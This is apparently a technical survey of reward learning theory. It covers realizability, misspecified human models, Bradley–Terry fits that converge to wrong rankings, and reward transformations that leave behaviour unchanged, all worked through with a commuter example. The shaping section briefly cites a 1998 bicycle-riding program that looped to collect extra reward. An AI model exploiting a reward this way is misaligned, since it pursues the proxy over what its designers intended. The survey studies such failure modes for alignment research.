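# Realizability and misspecification in formal models of learning objectives

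## Reward learning and the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from evidence about that person and represents it as a reward function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Engineers use it when they cannot write a good reward function by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving. They could drive well enough, but did not believe they could state exactly how a driver should weigh following distance against speed, distance from pedestrians and choice of lane.

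No one can observe a reward function directly, so a program must infer it from people's actions or answers to questions. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people's rewards lead to what they do and say. The theorist Joar Skalse notes in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that every reward-learning method needs such an assumption, whatever data it uses. Formal models usually also assume that the person's true reward function is among those the program can consider. If both assumptions hold, the truth is one of the program's hypotheses, which learning theorists call realizability; otherwise, the program's model is misspecified.

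### Rewards, policies and regret

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which models an agent acting step by step in an uncertain world. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function τ that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s') scores each transition from state s through action a to state s', and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies reward once for every step of delay.

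Suppose a commuter stands at a junction on her way home. If she turns off, she immediately gets bread worth 2 to her at a bakery. If she walks on, she reaches a restaurant one step later. With probability 3/4 it has a free table and she gets dinner, which is worth 4 to her. Otherwise she goes home with nothing. The restaurant has a front door and a side door, and she does not care which she uses. The junction, the restaurant entrance and home are states, the probability 3/4 is part of τ, and 2 and 4 are values of R. Let γ be 0.9.

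A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a course of events is its total discounted reward, Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and J(π) is the expected return of π. If the commuter always turns off, J is 2. If she always walks on, J is 0.9 × 3/4 × 4 = 2.7, so walking on is optimal. A policy's regret is the best policy's true expected return minus its own, so always turning off has a regret of 0.7. Q⋆(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. At the junction, Q⋆ is 2 for turning off and 2.7 for walking on.

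A planning program computes a policy from R, whereas reward learning infers R from people's choices. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the data are demonstrations. The program uses a record of which way the commuter turned each evening to infer what bread and dinner are worth to her. In learning from comparisons, someone asks her which of two outcomes she prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models, also uses comparisons. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and further training shifts the language model towards responses that score well under that function.

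### Four models of the person

The human model is the assumed link from rewards to behaviour or judgments. Most work on IRL uses one of three human models, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call the standard models in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Under the optimal model, the person only ever takes actions with the highest value:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q⋆(s, a) = max over b of Q⋆(s, b).

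The commuter then walks on every single evening. One evening with bread would refute any reward function that makes walking on strictly better, which is awkward, since people make mistakes. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for them by letting the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q⋆(s, b)).

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. The commuter walks on with probability 0.67 when β = 1 and 0.97 when β = 5.

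In the maximal causal entropy (MCE) model the person maximises return plus a bonus for randomness,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ],

where H is Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is, and α is the weight of the bonus. The solution again has the exponential form, with 1/α in place of β, but Q⋆ gives way to a "soft" value that counts future randomness as a good:

Qα(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ α log Σ_b exp(Qα(s', b)/α) ].

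Here, with α = 1, the two equally good doors add log 2, about 0.69, to the value of standing in front of the restaurant, which raises the probability of walking on from 0.67 to 0.79. Skalse and Abate defend the model as a rough picture of bounded rationality. Someone who knows they make mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with tight connections, and the entropy bonus favours plans that leave such room for error.

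The fourth model is for comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

so the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference in reward. If someone asks the commuter to compare two whole courses of events, the rewards in the formula are returns. A walk that ends in dinner has return 3.6 against 2 for bread, and she prefers it with probability 0.83. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents this as the prevalent way to learn from pairwise comparisons, and adds that researchers tacitly assume the fitted function to have the same optimal policy as the true reward.

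### The two parts of realizability

Skalse and Abate model a learner with unlimited data as arriving at a reward function R̂ with f(R̂) = g(R⋆), where R⋆ is the person's true reward function, g is the process that really turns rewards into data, and f is the learner's human model. If the human model were right, R̂ would have produced exactly the data the learner received. Realizability requires both that R⋆ lie in the class of reward functions the learner searches and that the human model be correct, f = g.

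Skalse and Abate let the learner search all reward functions on a finite set of states and actions, so in their analysis only the human model can be misspecified. In other work, they give examples of natural preferences that no reward function expresses, so even this class is incomplete.

Both parts are already present in the paper that set out the first IRL algorithms. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took the observed behaviour to be optimal and characterised every reward function that would make it so. Suppose reward depends only on the state and the person takes action 1 everywhere. Let the matrix P₁ hold the transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ those under some other action a. The person's policy then has values V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. It is optimal if the states that action 1 leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as those that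 any other action leads to:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state, for every other action a.

The reward of the current state drops out because it is the same whichever action the person takes. Oh derives this step from the Bellman equations in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. These inequalities all assume that the person is optimal. The reward class is a separate choice. Ng and Russell first used a table with a free entry for each state, which can represent any reward that depends only on the state. For large state spaces, they used a weighted sum of features, which can represent far fewer rewards. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities because it makes every policy optimal. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that also maximises other desirable properties.

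Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), replaced the single answer with a probability distribution. They treat the person's reward function as a draw from a known prior, and combine it with the Boltzmann-rational model to get

P(R | data) ∝ exp(α Σᵢ Q⋆(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) × P(R),

where α now plays the part of β. The first half of realizability has become a condition on the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies, so a reward function with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the person does. One of their suggested priors is uniform between −Rmax and Rmax, and it excludes anyone who cares about some state more than Rmax allows. The second half sits in the exponential, together with an assumption that the person follows a fixed policy and is not still exploring. Ramachandran and Amir did not keep to this in their own tests. Their simulated experts were an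 agent that had not finished learning its task and a planner that looked a limited number of steps ahead, neither of them Boltzmann-rational, and the method still did better than Ng and Russell's on both the inferred reward and the resulting policy. The comparison ranks two methods. It does not measure what the wrong human model cost.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the robot acts alongside the human instead of only observing. Both receive the human's reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), but only the human knows the parameter θ. Both know the prior from which θ is drawn, so the true reward is again among the robot's hypotheses by construction. To update its belief about θ from the human's actions, the robot also needs to know the human's policy, which specifies the action the human would take for each value of θ.

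In an office-supplies example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human who maximises her own immediate reward makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects her to behave this way, and starts from a uniform prior, infers that θ is below a half, takes the average of 1/4 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that θ is exactly a half and made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own items and gained 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general and conclude that the demonstrator has an incentive to depart from the robot's assumptions. A robot can expect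 a human who teaches in this way, but then it has to know which teaching policy she follows. The optimal solution to the game assumes that the two could coordinate before she learned θ.

The usual theoretical setup for language models is a linear reward with Bradley–Terry comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the reward of response y to prompt x as η·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of features taken from the language model itself (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA) and η is the list of weights to learn. Fitting η is then a logistic regression on the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. Theorems for this setup explicitly assume both parts of realizability. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) lists Bradley–Terry data as one assumption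 and "linear reward realizability", which it calls standard, as another.

Linear realizability requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the model's features, which is a stronger assumption than it may seem when those features come from a large neural network. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) warns that fitting a linear layer on top of a frozen network does not by itself establish that this assumption holds. If it doesn't hold, some approximation error can remain however many comparisons the annotators supply.

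### Two other sources of error

A learned reward can be wrong even when the model is right, most simply because there is too little data. Suppose the commuter is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and the learner knows this. She walks on with probability 0.67, which corresponds to a difference of 0.7 between the two values. Over ten evenings she might easily walk on eight times, and the learner would then estimate the difference at about 1.4. A thousand evenings of data would mostly remove this error.

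They would not resolve partial identifiability, where several reward functions fit unlimited data equally well. The commuter's choices show only that 0.675 times the worth of dinner, minus the worth of bread, equals 0.7. Bread at 2 and dinner at 4 satisfy this, and so do bread at 1 and dinner at about 2.52. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that the reward function is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour. Comparisons have the same limitation because, as Liu and colleagues note, only differences in reward affect them.

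This ambiguity is often harmless. Walking on is the better choice under both pairs of numbers, and Skalse and Abate prove that under any of the three standard models the ambiguity causes no problems as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment it was learned in. But if the chance of a table falls to one half, bread becomes the better choice under the first pair, while dinner is still better under the second.

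Like partial identifiability, misspecification remains however much data the learner has. But when the model is correct and the reward function is only partially identifiable, the true reward function is still among those that fit the data. When the human model is wrong, f(R⋆) may differ from g(R⋆), and then the true reward function does not fit the data. The learner rules it out and becomes more confident in a different answer as evidence accumulates.

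### Why the human models are false of people

All three standard models of behaviour discount exponentially, by the same factor for each step. Skalse and Abate cite behavioural research going back to Richard Thaler's work in 1981, which suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. A hyperbolic discounter divides a reward's value by roughly one plus the delay, so the first step of waiting reduces the value much more than the sixth.

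Suppose the commuter is such a person. Five steps before the junction, bread is worth 2/6 = 0.33 to her and the chance of dinner 3/7 = 0.43, so she plans to eat out. At the junction, bread is worth 2 and the chance of dinner 3/2 = 1.5, so she buys bread. An exponential discounter would not change her mind like this, because moving both options closer scales their values equally. A learner that uses the optimal model with γ = 0.9 and sees her buy bread every evening must conclude that dinner is worth at most 1.48 times as much as bread, when it is actually worth twice as much. The learner cannot detect this mistake from her turns at the junction, because an optimal person with different tastes would have made the same turns.

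Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. In all three models, only expected return matters, so a 3/4 chance of a dinner worth 4 is as good as a guaranteed 3. Skalse and Abate cite the classic evidence from Allais, Ellsberg, and Kahneman and Tversky that people are often sensitive to risk in ways these models rule out. A commuter who hates the thought of going home hungry may well choose the bread, and a learner would again underestimate how much she likes the restaurant.

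False beliefs are a third possible cause of the same record. The models compute Q⋆ from the true transition function, as though the person knew it. If the commuter wrongly thinks the restaurant has a table only one night in four, she estimates that walking on is worth 0.9, so she buys bread even though she wants dinner as much as ever.

Applying the comparison model to a pool of annotators means assuming that they all share one reward function and one kind of noise. Liu and colleagues note that annotators actually differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring this can bias the estimated reward. A common fix is to give each annotator a separate reliability parameter, which helps with carelessness but not with disagreement about what is good. Researchers know about these problems but mostly keep using the model. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment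 Sampling* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry assumption as widely used and potentially limiting, but adopts it for experiments with simulated preferences, alongside an alternative for preferences without noise.

Advances in psychology would reduce the gap, but Skalse and Abate doubt that it could ever close, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

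### Copying people and finding out what they want

How much a wrong reward function matters depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2023) distinguish two purposes in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In imitation learning, the reward function is a means of reproducing good behaviour, while in preference elicitation, the aim is to learn the reward function itself in order to understand what a person wants.

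Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert without finding the true reward. They assume that this reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s) of known features, such as, in a driving task, whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of expected discounted totals of the features. If a new policy's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's for every w of bounded size. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not find the true w.

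The argument depends little on either half of realizability. It holds even if the expert is not optimal. If the true reward includes a part that the features cannot express, the policy falls short of the expert by an amount at most proportional to the largest value of that part.

The guarantee is that the program will perform close to the expert's level in the environment where the expert acted. A program that imitates the hyperbolic commuter buys bread every evening. Judged by her own preferences, it does as well as she does, with the same regret of 0.7. A program meant to help her must take into account that she would rather have had dinner, but the reward function it inferred from her turns at the junction may imply that she would not.

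Ramachandran and Amir use a separate loss for each aim. One measures the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and the other measures the return that a policy gives up. An estimate can do badly on the first while its policy does well on the second. They also argue that a reward function is useful because a program can use it to compute a new policy when the environment changes. An imitator with the wrong reward function is no longer protected in that case, because the new policy depends on the reward values and there is no expert behaviour in the new environment to match.

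## What a learner converges to when the truth is not in its class

A learner with a wrong model grows confident in a false answer, and statisticians worked out long ago which one. It is the hypothesis whose predictions come closest to the real data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If an observation x really has probability g(x), and a hypothesis gives it probability f(x), the divergence is

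D(g ‖ f) = Σₓ g(x) log( g(x) / f(x) ).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to a hypothesis measures how much less log-probability the hypothesis assigns to each observation, on average, than the true distribution does. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

### The closest hypothesis

Maximum likelihood selects the hypothesis that gives the data the highest probability. Lecture notes from Stanford University explain briefly why this leads to the smallest divergence. As observations accumulate, the average log-probability of the data under a hypothesis approaches

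E[log f(X)] = E[log g(X)] − D(g ‖ f),

where X follows the true distribution g. The first term on the right is the same for every hypothesis, so the one with the smallest divergence wins. White treated the problem rigorously in 1982, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. The estimate converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the right value of the quantity the researcher cares about. The standard significance tests are no longer valid.

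In Bayesian learning, the odds of one hypothesis against another after n observations are roughly the prior odds times exp(n(D₂ − D₁)), where D₁ and D₂ are their respective divergences. Even a tiny difference in divergence therefore becomes overwhelming if n is large enough. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates in a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution of the data. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved for a very general class of models that the posterior concentrates around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence among those the prior allows.

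Suppose the commuter wrongly believes that the restaurant has a table only one night in four. If she is otherwise Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she chooses the restaurant on 25% of evenings. A learner assumes she knows the true chance of a table and initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses: dinner is worth 4 to her, which is true, or it is worth 2. The true reward function predicts that she chooses the restaurant on 67% of evenings, and the false one predicts 34%. Both predictions are wrong, but the false reward function's is closer, with a divergence from her actual behavior of 0.02, compared with 0.37 for the true one. After 30 evenings, the odds against her true reward function are typically about 32,000 to 1.

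Letting the learner consider more reward functions makes this worse. If it keeps bread at its true value of 2 but can give dinner any value, it settles on 1.33, which predicts her behaviour perfectly but is further from the true value of 4 than the previous answer. The divergence compares distributions of behaviour, so when the human model is wrong, a learner can reduce it by moving the reward function away from the truth. Observing more evenings reduces the random error around 1.33 but does not move the learner towards 4. White also developed tests for misspecification, but the record contains no evidence of this error, as with the hyperbolic commuter. The learner's uncertainty still disappears, which is a particular problem for an agent that defers to people only because it is unsure what they want.

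The posterior does not always converge. Suppose a learner watches flips of a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, that heads come up 40% of the time or 60%. Both are equally far from the truth. The log-odds between them equal the number of heads minus the number of tails, times log 1.5, which is a random walk. After 10,000 flips the log-odds are typically 30 or 40 away from zero, so the learner is practically certain of one hypothesis, but if the flips continue forever, the favored hypothesis will change infinitely often. Berk's 1966 paper has an example in which the posterior does not converge in any sense. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does narrow to a single point, without assuming that the model is true.

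A misspecified learner can still converge to the true parameter. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a learner that assumes logistic noise in noiseless comparisons. The learner's estimate may not converge to the true parameter, but it does if the errors caused by the false assumption cancel out across pairs, as they do for Gaussian and Laplace distributions when the reward is the log-probability of a sample.

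### Comparisons that no reward function fits

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference in their rewards, so the log-odds of preferring A to C must equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that for a finite set of options, some reward function reproduces all the preference probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

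Developers fit the model whether or not their data pass this test. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what they get. Let ω be the real probability that response y beats response y′ for prompt x, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss of a reward function r is

loss(r) = C + Z · E[ D( ω ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) ) ],

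where C and Z do not depend on r, and the average gives each pair a weight equal to its share of the comparisons. Training therefore finds the KL projection of the true preferences, meaning the closest set of preferences that a reward function in the class can express. If the class contains a reward function that reproduces ω, the projection is ω itself.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this with synthetic data. They generated comparisons from a Bradley–Terry model with a known score r*. They then distorted the probabilities so that no reward function could reproduce them, in a way that kept r* as the projection. They trained a model on each kind of data, with these average errors:

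| Comparisons | Error in score, undistorted | Error in score, distorted | Error in probabilities, undistorted | Error in probabilities, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

Both models approach r*, and the difference between them in the last row is within the noise. With distorted data, though, the predicted probabilities are still 6.6 percentage points off after 131,072 comparisons. The experiment confirms that training leads toward r*, but it cannot show whether r* is a good outcome, because Pukdee and colleagues chose the distortion so that r* would be the projection.

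They also note that the problem does not arise if the process that generates the data draws the winning and losing responses independently for each prompt, because some reward function then fits exactly. They warn that the model may be wrong for datasets in which someone made the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

### An example with three options

Suppose annotators compare A, B and C in pairs, each pair equally often, and prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 73.1%. The log-odds are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. For a reward function to fit all three, the log-odds of A over C would have to be 1.1, the sum of the other two, instead of 0.2.

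To find the closest reward function, differentiate the loss with respect to the reward of one option y. At the minimum, the predicted wins of every option equal its actual wins:

Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z P(y preferred to z).

If each option also counts half a win against itself, the left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every option, so a higher total of wins means a higher reward. This short proof appears in a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The resulting order is that of the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century that scores candidates by their average success against the others. Here the totals are

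- A: 0.525 + 0.550 = 1.075
- B: 0.475 + 0.731 = 1.206
- C: 0.450 + 0.269 = 0.719

The fitted model ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. With the reward of C set to 0, the solution gives B a reward of 0.67 and A a reward of 0.49. The model therefore predicts that A beats B 45.5% of the time, A beats C 62.0% and B beats C 66.1%. Each prediction is wrong by 7 percentage points, but only the first gets the majority preference wrong.

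More data strengthens the evidence for the mistaken ranking. The best-fitting reward function that puts B first typically makes the data about 7 times as probable as the best-fitting one that does not when there are 1,000 comparisons, and about 300 million times as probable when there are 10,000.

Whether choosing B is a mistake depends on what the percentages mean. If they reflect people with different values, B may be a reasonable choice. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over options that win narrow majorities, and voting theorists have long disagreed about whether it should. But if A, B and C have true rewards and the percentages partly reflect how hard it is to judge them, B can be the wrong answer.

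### When some differences are hard to see

Xing models this second possibility. The log-odds of preferring y to y′ become

η + β (R(y) − R(y′)),

where R is the reward the annotators would assign after careful thought. The multiplier β is the attention a comparison gets, and η is a bias, such as a tendency to pick the answer shown first. The model draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of finding out which option is better.

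Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there is no bias. A is the best answer but so technical that annotators can hardly judge it, so β is 0.1 in both comparisons with A. B and C are easy to tell apart, so β is 1. These numbers produce exactly the percentages above. Annotators are right more often than not about every pair, but a learner with unlimited data still ranks B first. B scores highest because it beats C in an easy comparison. Xing's example has the same structure, with log-odds in the ratio 1:1:5.

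For small log-odds, Xing shows that the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately a weighted least-squares fit,

r ≈ (MᵀWM)⁺ MᵀW ℓ,

where ℓ lists the log-odds of the pairs, M is the matrix that turns rewards into pairwise differences, ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse and W holds each pair's share of the comparisons. Since W is in the formula, the learned ranking depends on which pairs the annotators see. If they compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, an exact fit gives 0.61 to A and 0.55 to B. A now comes first, although no annotator has changed their mind about anything.

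A natural response is to estimate attention together with reward. Xing proves that choices alone are not enough for this, because for any reward function and any levels of attention, there are biases η that would produce the same data. If there are no biases but attention can vary freely, the data determine only which option in each compared pair is better. In the example, this is enough to rank A above B above C, but not to determine how far apart they are. Even the ranking can take many comparisons when attention is low. By Xing's lower bound, it takes at least 325 comparisons of A and B to tell which is better with 95% reliability, while the bound for B and C is 4.

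Xing also looked for such inconsistencies in real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. After excluding ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Cyclic patterns that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, weighted by votes, whereas sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, compared with 0.015 bits in the three-option example. The evidence weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win, and Xing acknowledges that pooling different people and prompts could also produce cycles. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore detectably but only slightly wrong about these votes. A small loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, though, because the loss in the three-option example is also small and is enough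 to put the wrong option first.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, also warn that Bradley–Terry leaderboards can be biased when the model is wrong. They propose choosing a score first and then estimating it directly from the preference probabilities. One candidate is the average win rate, which puts B first in the example. Another is rank centrality, which is based on a hypothetical rater who keeps switching between options and is more likely to move to one that often beats the current one. Each option's score is the share of time the rater spends on it. This puts A first, with 35.7% against 35.0% for B.

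### Reward classes that are too small

In the earlier three-option example, the learner could give every option its own reward. A reward model for language has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes rewards from features, which limits the rankings it can produce. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a minimal example with three options whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order, which excludes the other four orders. Suppose the feature is length, and someone always prefers the medium answer to the long one and the long one to the short one. A linear Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of 0.76 and ranks the long answer first. The person's true reward function is outside the class, and repeating the same comparisons leaves the weight at 0.76.

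The fit can fail even when the class contains good answers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, assume that every voter has a linear reward function and that the learner fits a single linear reward function to all their comparisons. They prove that the fitted function can rank one option above another even when every voter prefers the second. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and for a broad family of other convex losses. The fit can therefore violate unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, which every standard voting rule satisfies.

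Ge and colleagues use six options in their proof, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. In this version with four answers, detail and accuracy are measured relative to answer F. Two-thirds of voters give detail a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 10. The other third want less detail and do not care about accuracy.

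| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Reward to two-thirds of voters | Reward to one-third of voters | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 12 | −2 | 0.81 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 11 | −1 | 0.59 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.014 |

Answer G is slightly less detailed than answer F but slightly more accurate, and every voter prefers G. If every voter compares every pair and always picks the answer they like better, the Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of 0.21 and accuracy a weight of 0.38, which puts G below F. The fit predicts that a voter will choose G over F 49.7% of the time, when the true figure is 100%.

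To rank G above F, the fit would need to weight accuracy more than five times as heavily as detail. But D and E differ only in detail, and two-thirds of voters prefer D. With so little weight on detail, the fit would predict a nearly even split between them. Making all the weights larger could correct this, but the predictions for the other pairs would then be far too confident. Ranking F and G correctly would reduce the loss only slightly, because they are so similar that any moderate weights give them almost the same reward. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement among voters keeps the weights small, and the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences have the most influence on how that limited weight is divided. They show that an explicit limit on the size of the weights can have the same effect even when there is only one voter and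 therefore no disagreement.

A learner that could give each answer its own reward would not make this mistake. As Halpern and colleagues note, it would rank by win rate, and anyone who prefers F to a third answer also prefers G to that answer, so G must win more often than F. The restriction to linear rewards is only part of the cause. Every voter's own reward function is linear and ranks G above F, so the class contains functions that respect the unanimous preference, but the one closest in KL divergence is not among them. Ge and colleagues use this fact in their own voting rule, which considers only linear rankings that respect every unanimous preference.

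Nasipuri and colleagues note that the original proof contains an incorrect value, which can be corrected without changing the result. Ge and colleagues give the majority weights of 1 and 1, but with those weights the majority would not prefer the option that everyone is supposed to prefer. A larger weight on the second feature, such as the 10 used here, fixes this.

A richer class does not always remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree d, using three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 options, which is eight options for quadratic rewards. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, of any fixed width of at least two and with bounded parameters. In each case they fix the class first and then construct a dataset on which unanimity fails. For any one of these datasets, a polynomial of high enough degree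 could give every option its own reward, and unanimity would hold. The theorems therefore do not establish how often large reward models fail in this way on the data that developers collect.

The fitted reward also depends on which options are compared. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared options all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Even then, the fitted ranking can contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair.

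Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from real annotators. They add a correction to each option's linear reward and minimise the total correction needed to satisfy both unanimous and majority preferences. A new response has no correction, so they also penalise the linear part for every comparison it gets wrong, and then use that part alone. On a dataset with separate labels from each annotator, the resulting linear reward violated 16.12% fewer of these preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. This figure combines unanimous and majority preferences, so it does not show how often the Bradley–Terry fit violated unanimous ones.

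## Changes to a reward function that leave behaviour unchanged

A learned reward function can differ from the true one without affecting behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by ten changes no decisions. Two other kinds of change also leave behaviour the same but are harder to recognise, and they limit what a learner can infer from each kind of data.

### Moving reward through time

Programs learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so engineers often add smaller rewards for progress. This can go wrong, as it did in 1998 when a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, repeatedly collecting the extra reward.

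Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* which additions are safe. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of every step from s to s′. This is potential shaping. Over a course of events s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted additions sum to

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

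Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′. When these terms are discounted and summed over n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected return J therefore changes by the same amount, and the added reward gives no advantage to going in a loop.

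Suppose the junction on the commuter's way home has potential 1, the restaurant entrance has potential 2, and home and the restaurant table, where her evening ends, have potential 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Junction to home, with bread | 2 | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 |
| Junction to restaurant entrance | 0 | 0 + 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Entrance to table, with dinner | 4 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |
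| Entrance to home, hungry | 0 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |

Buying bread is now worth 1 instead of 2, and walking on is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × (3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2) = 1.7 instead of 2.7. Both values have fallen by 1, the potential of the junction, so the regret of buying bread is still 0.7. But the shaped function describes the commuter differently, implying that she enjoys the walk and hates going home hungry.

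If the process never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If the process can end, a bonus at every step favours longer episodes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) therefore require terminal states to have zero potential in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

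### Moving reward between outcomes

Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from positive scaling, no other change is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Once the transition probabilities are fixed, there is one more. Skalse and colleagues call it S′-redistribution. It moves reward among the possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each action the same:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a.

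At the restaurant door, the commuter gets a reward of 4 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3. A reward of 3 whether or not she gets a table has the same average. So does a reward of 2 for dinner and 6 for going home hungry, although it would mean that she prefers to find the restaurant full. Walking on is worth 2.7 under all three rewards. Transitions that never happen can have any reward.

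Skalse and Abate proved that, for a given τ and γ, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

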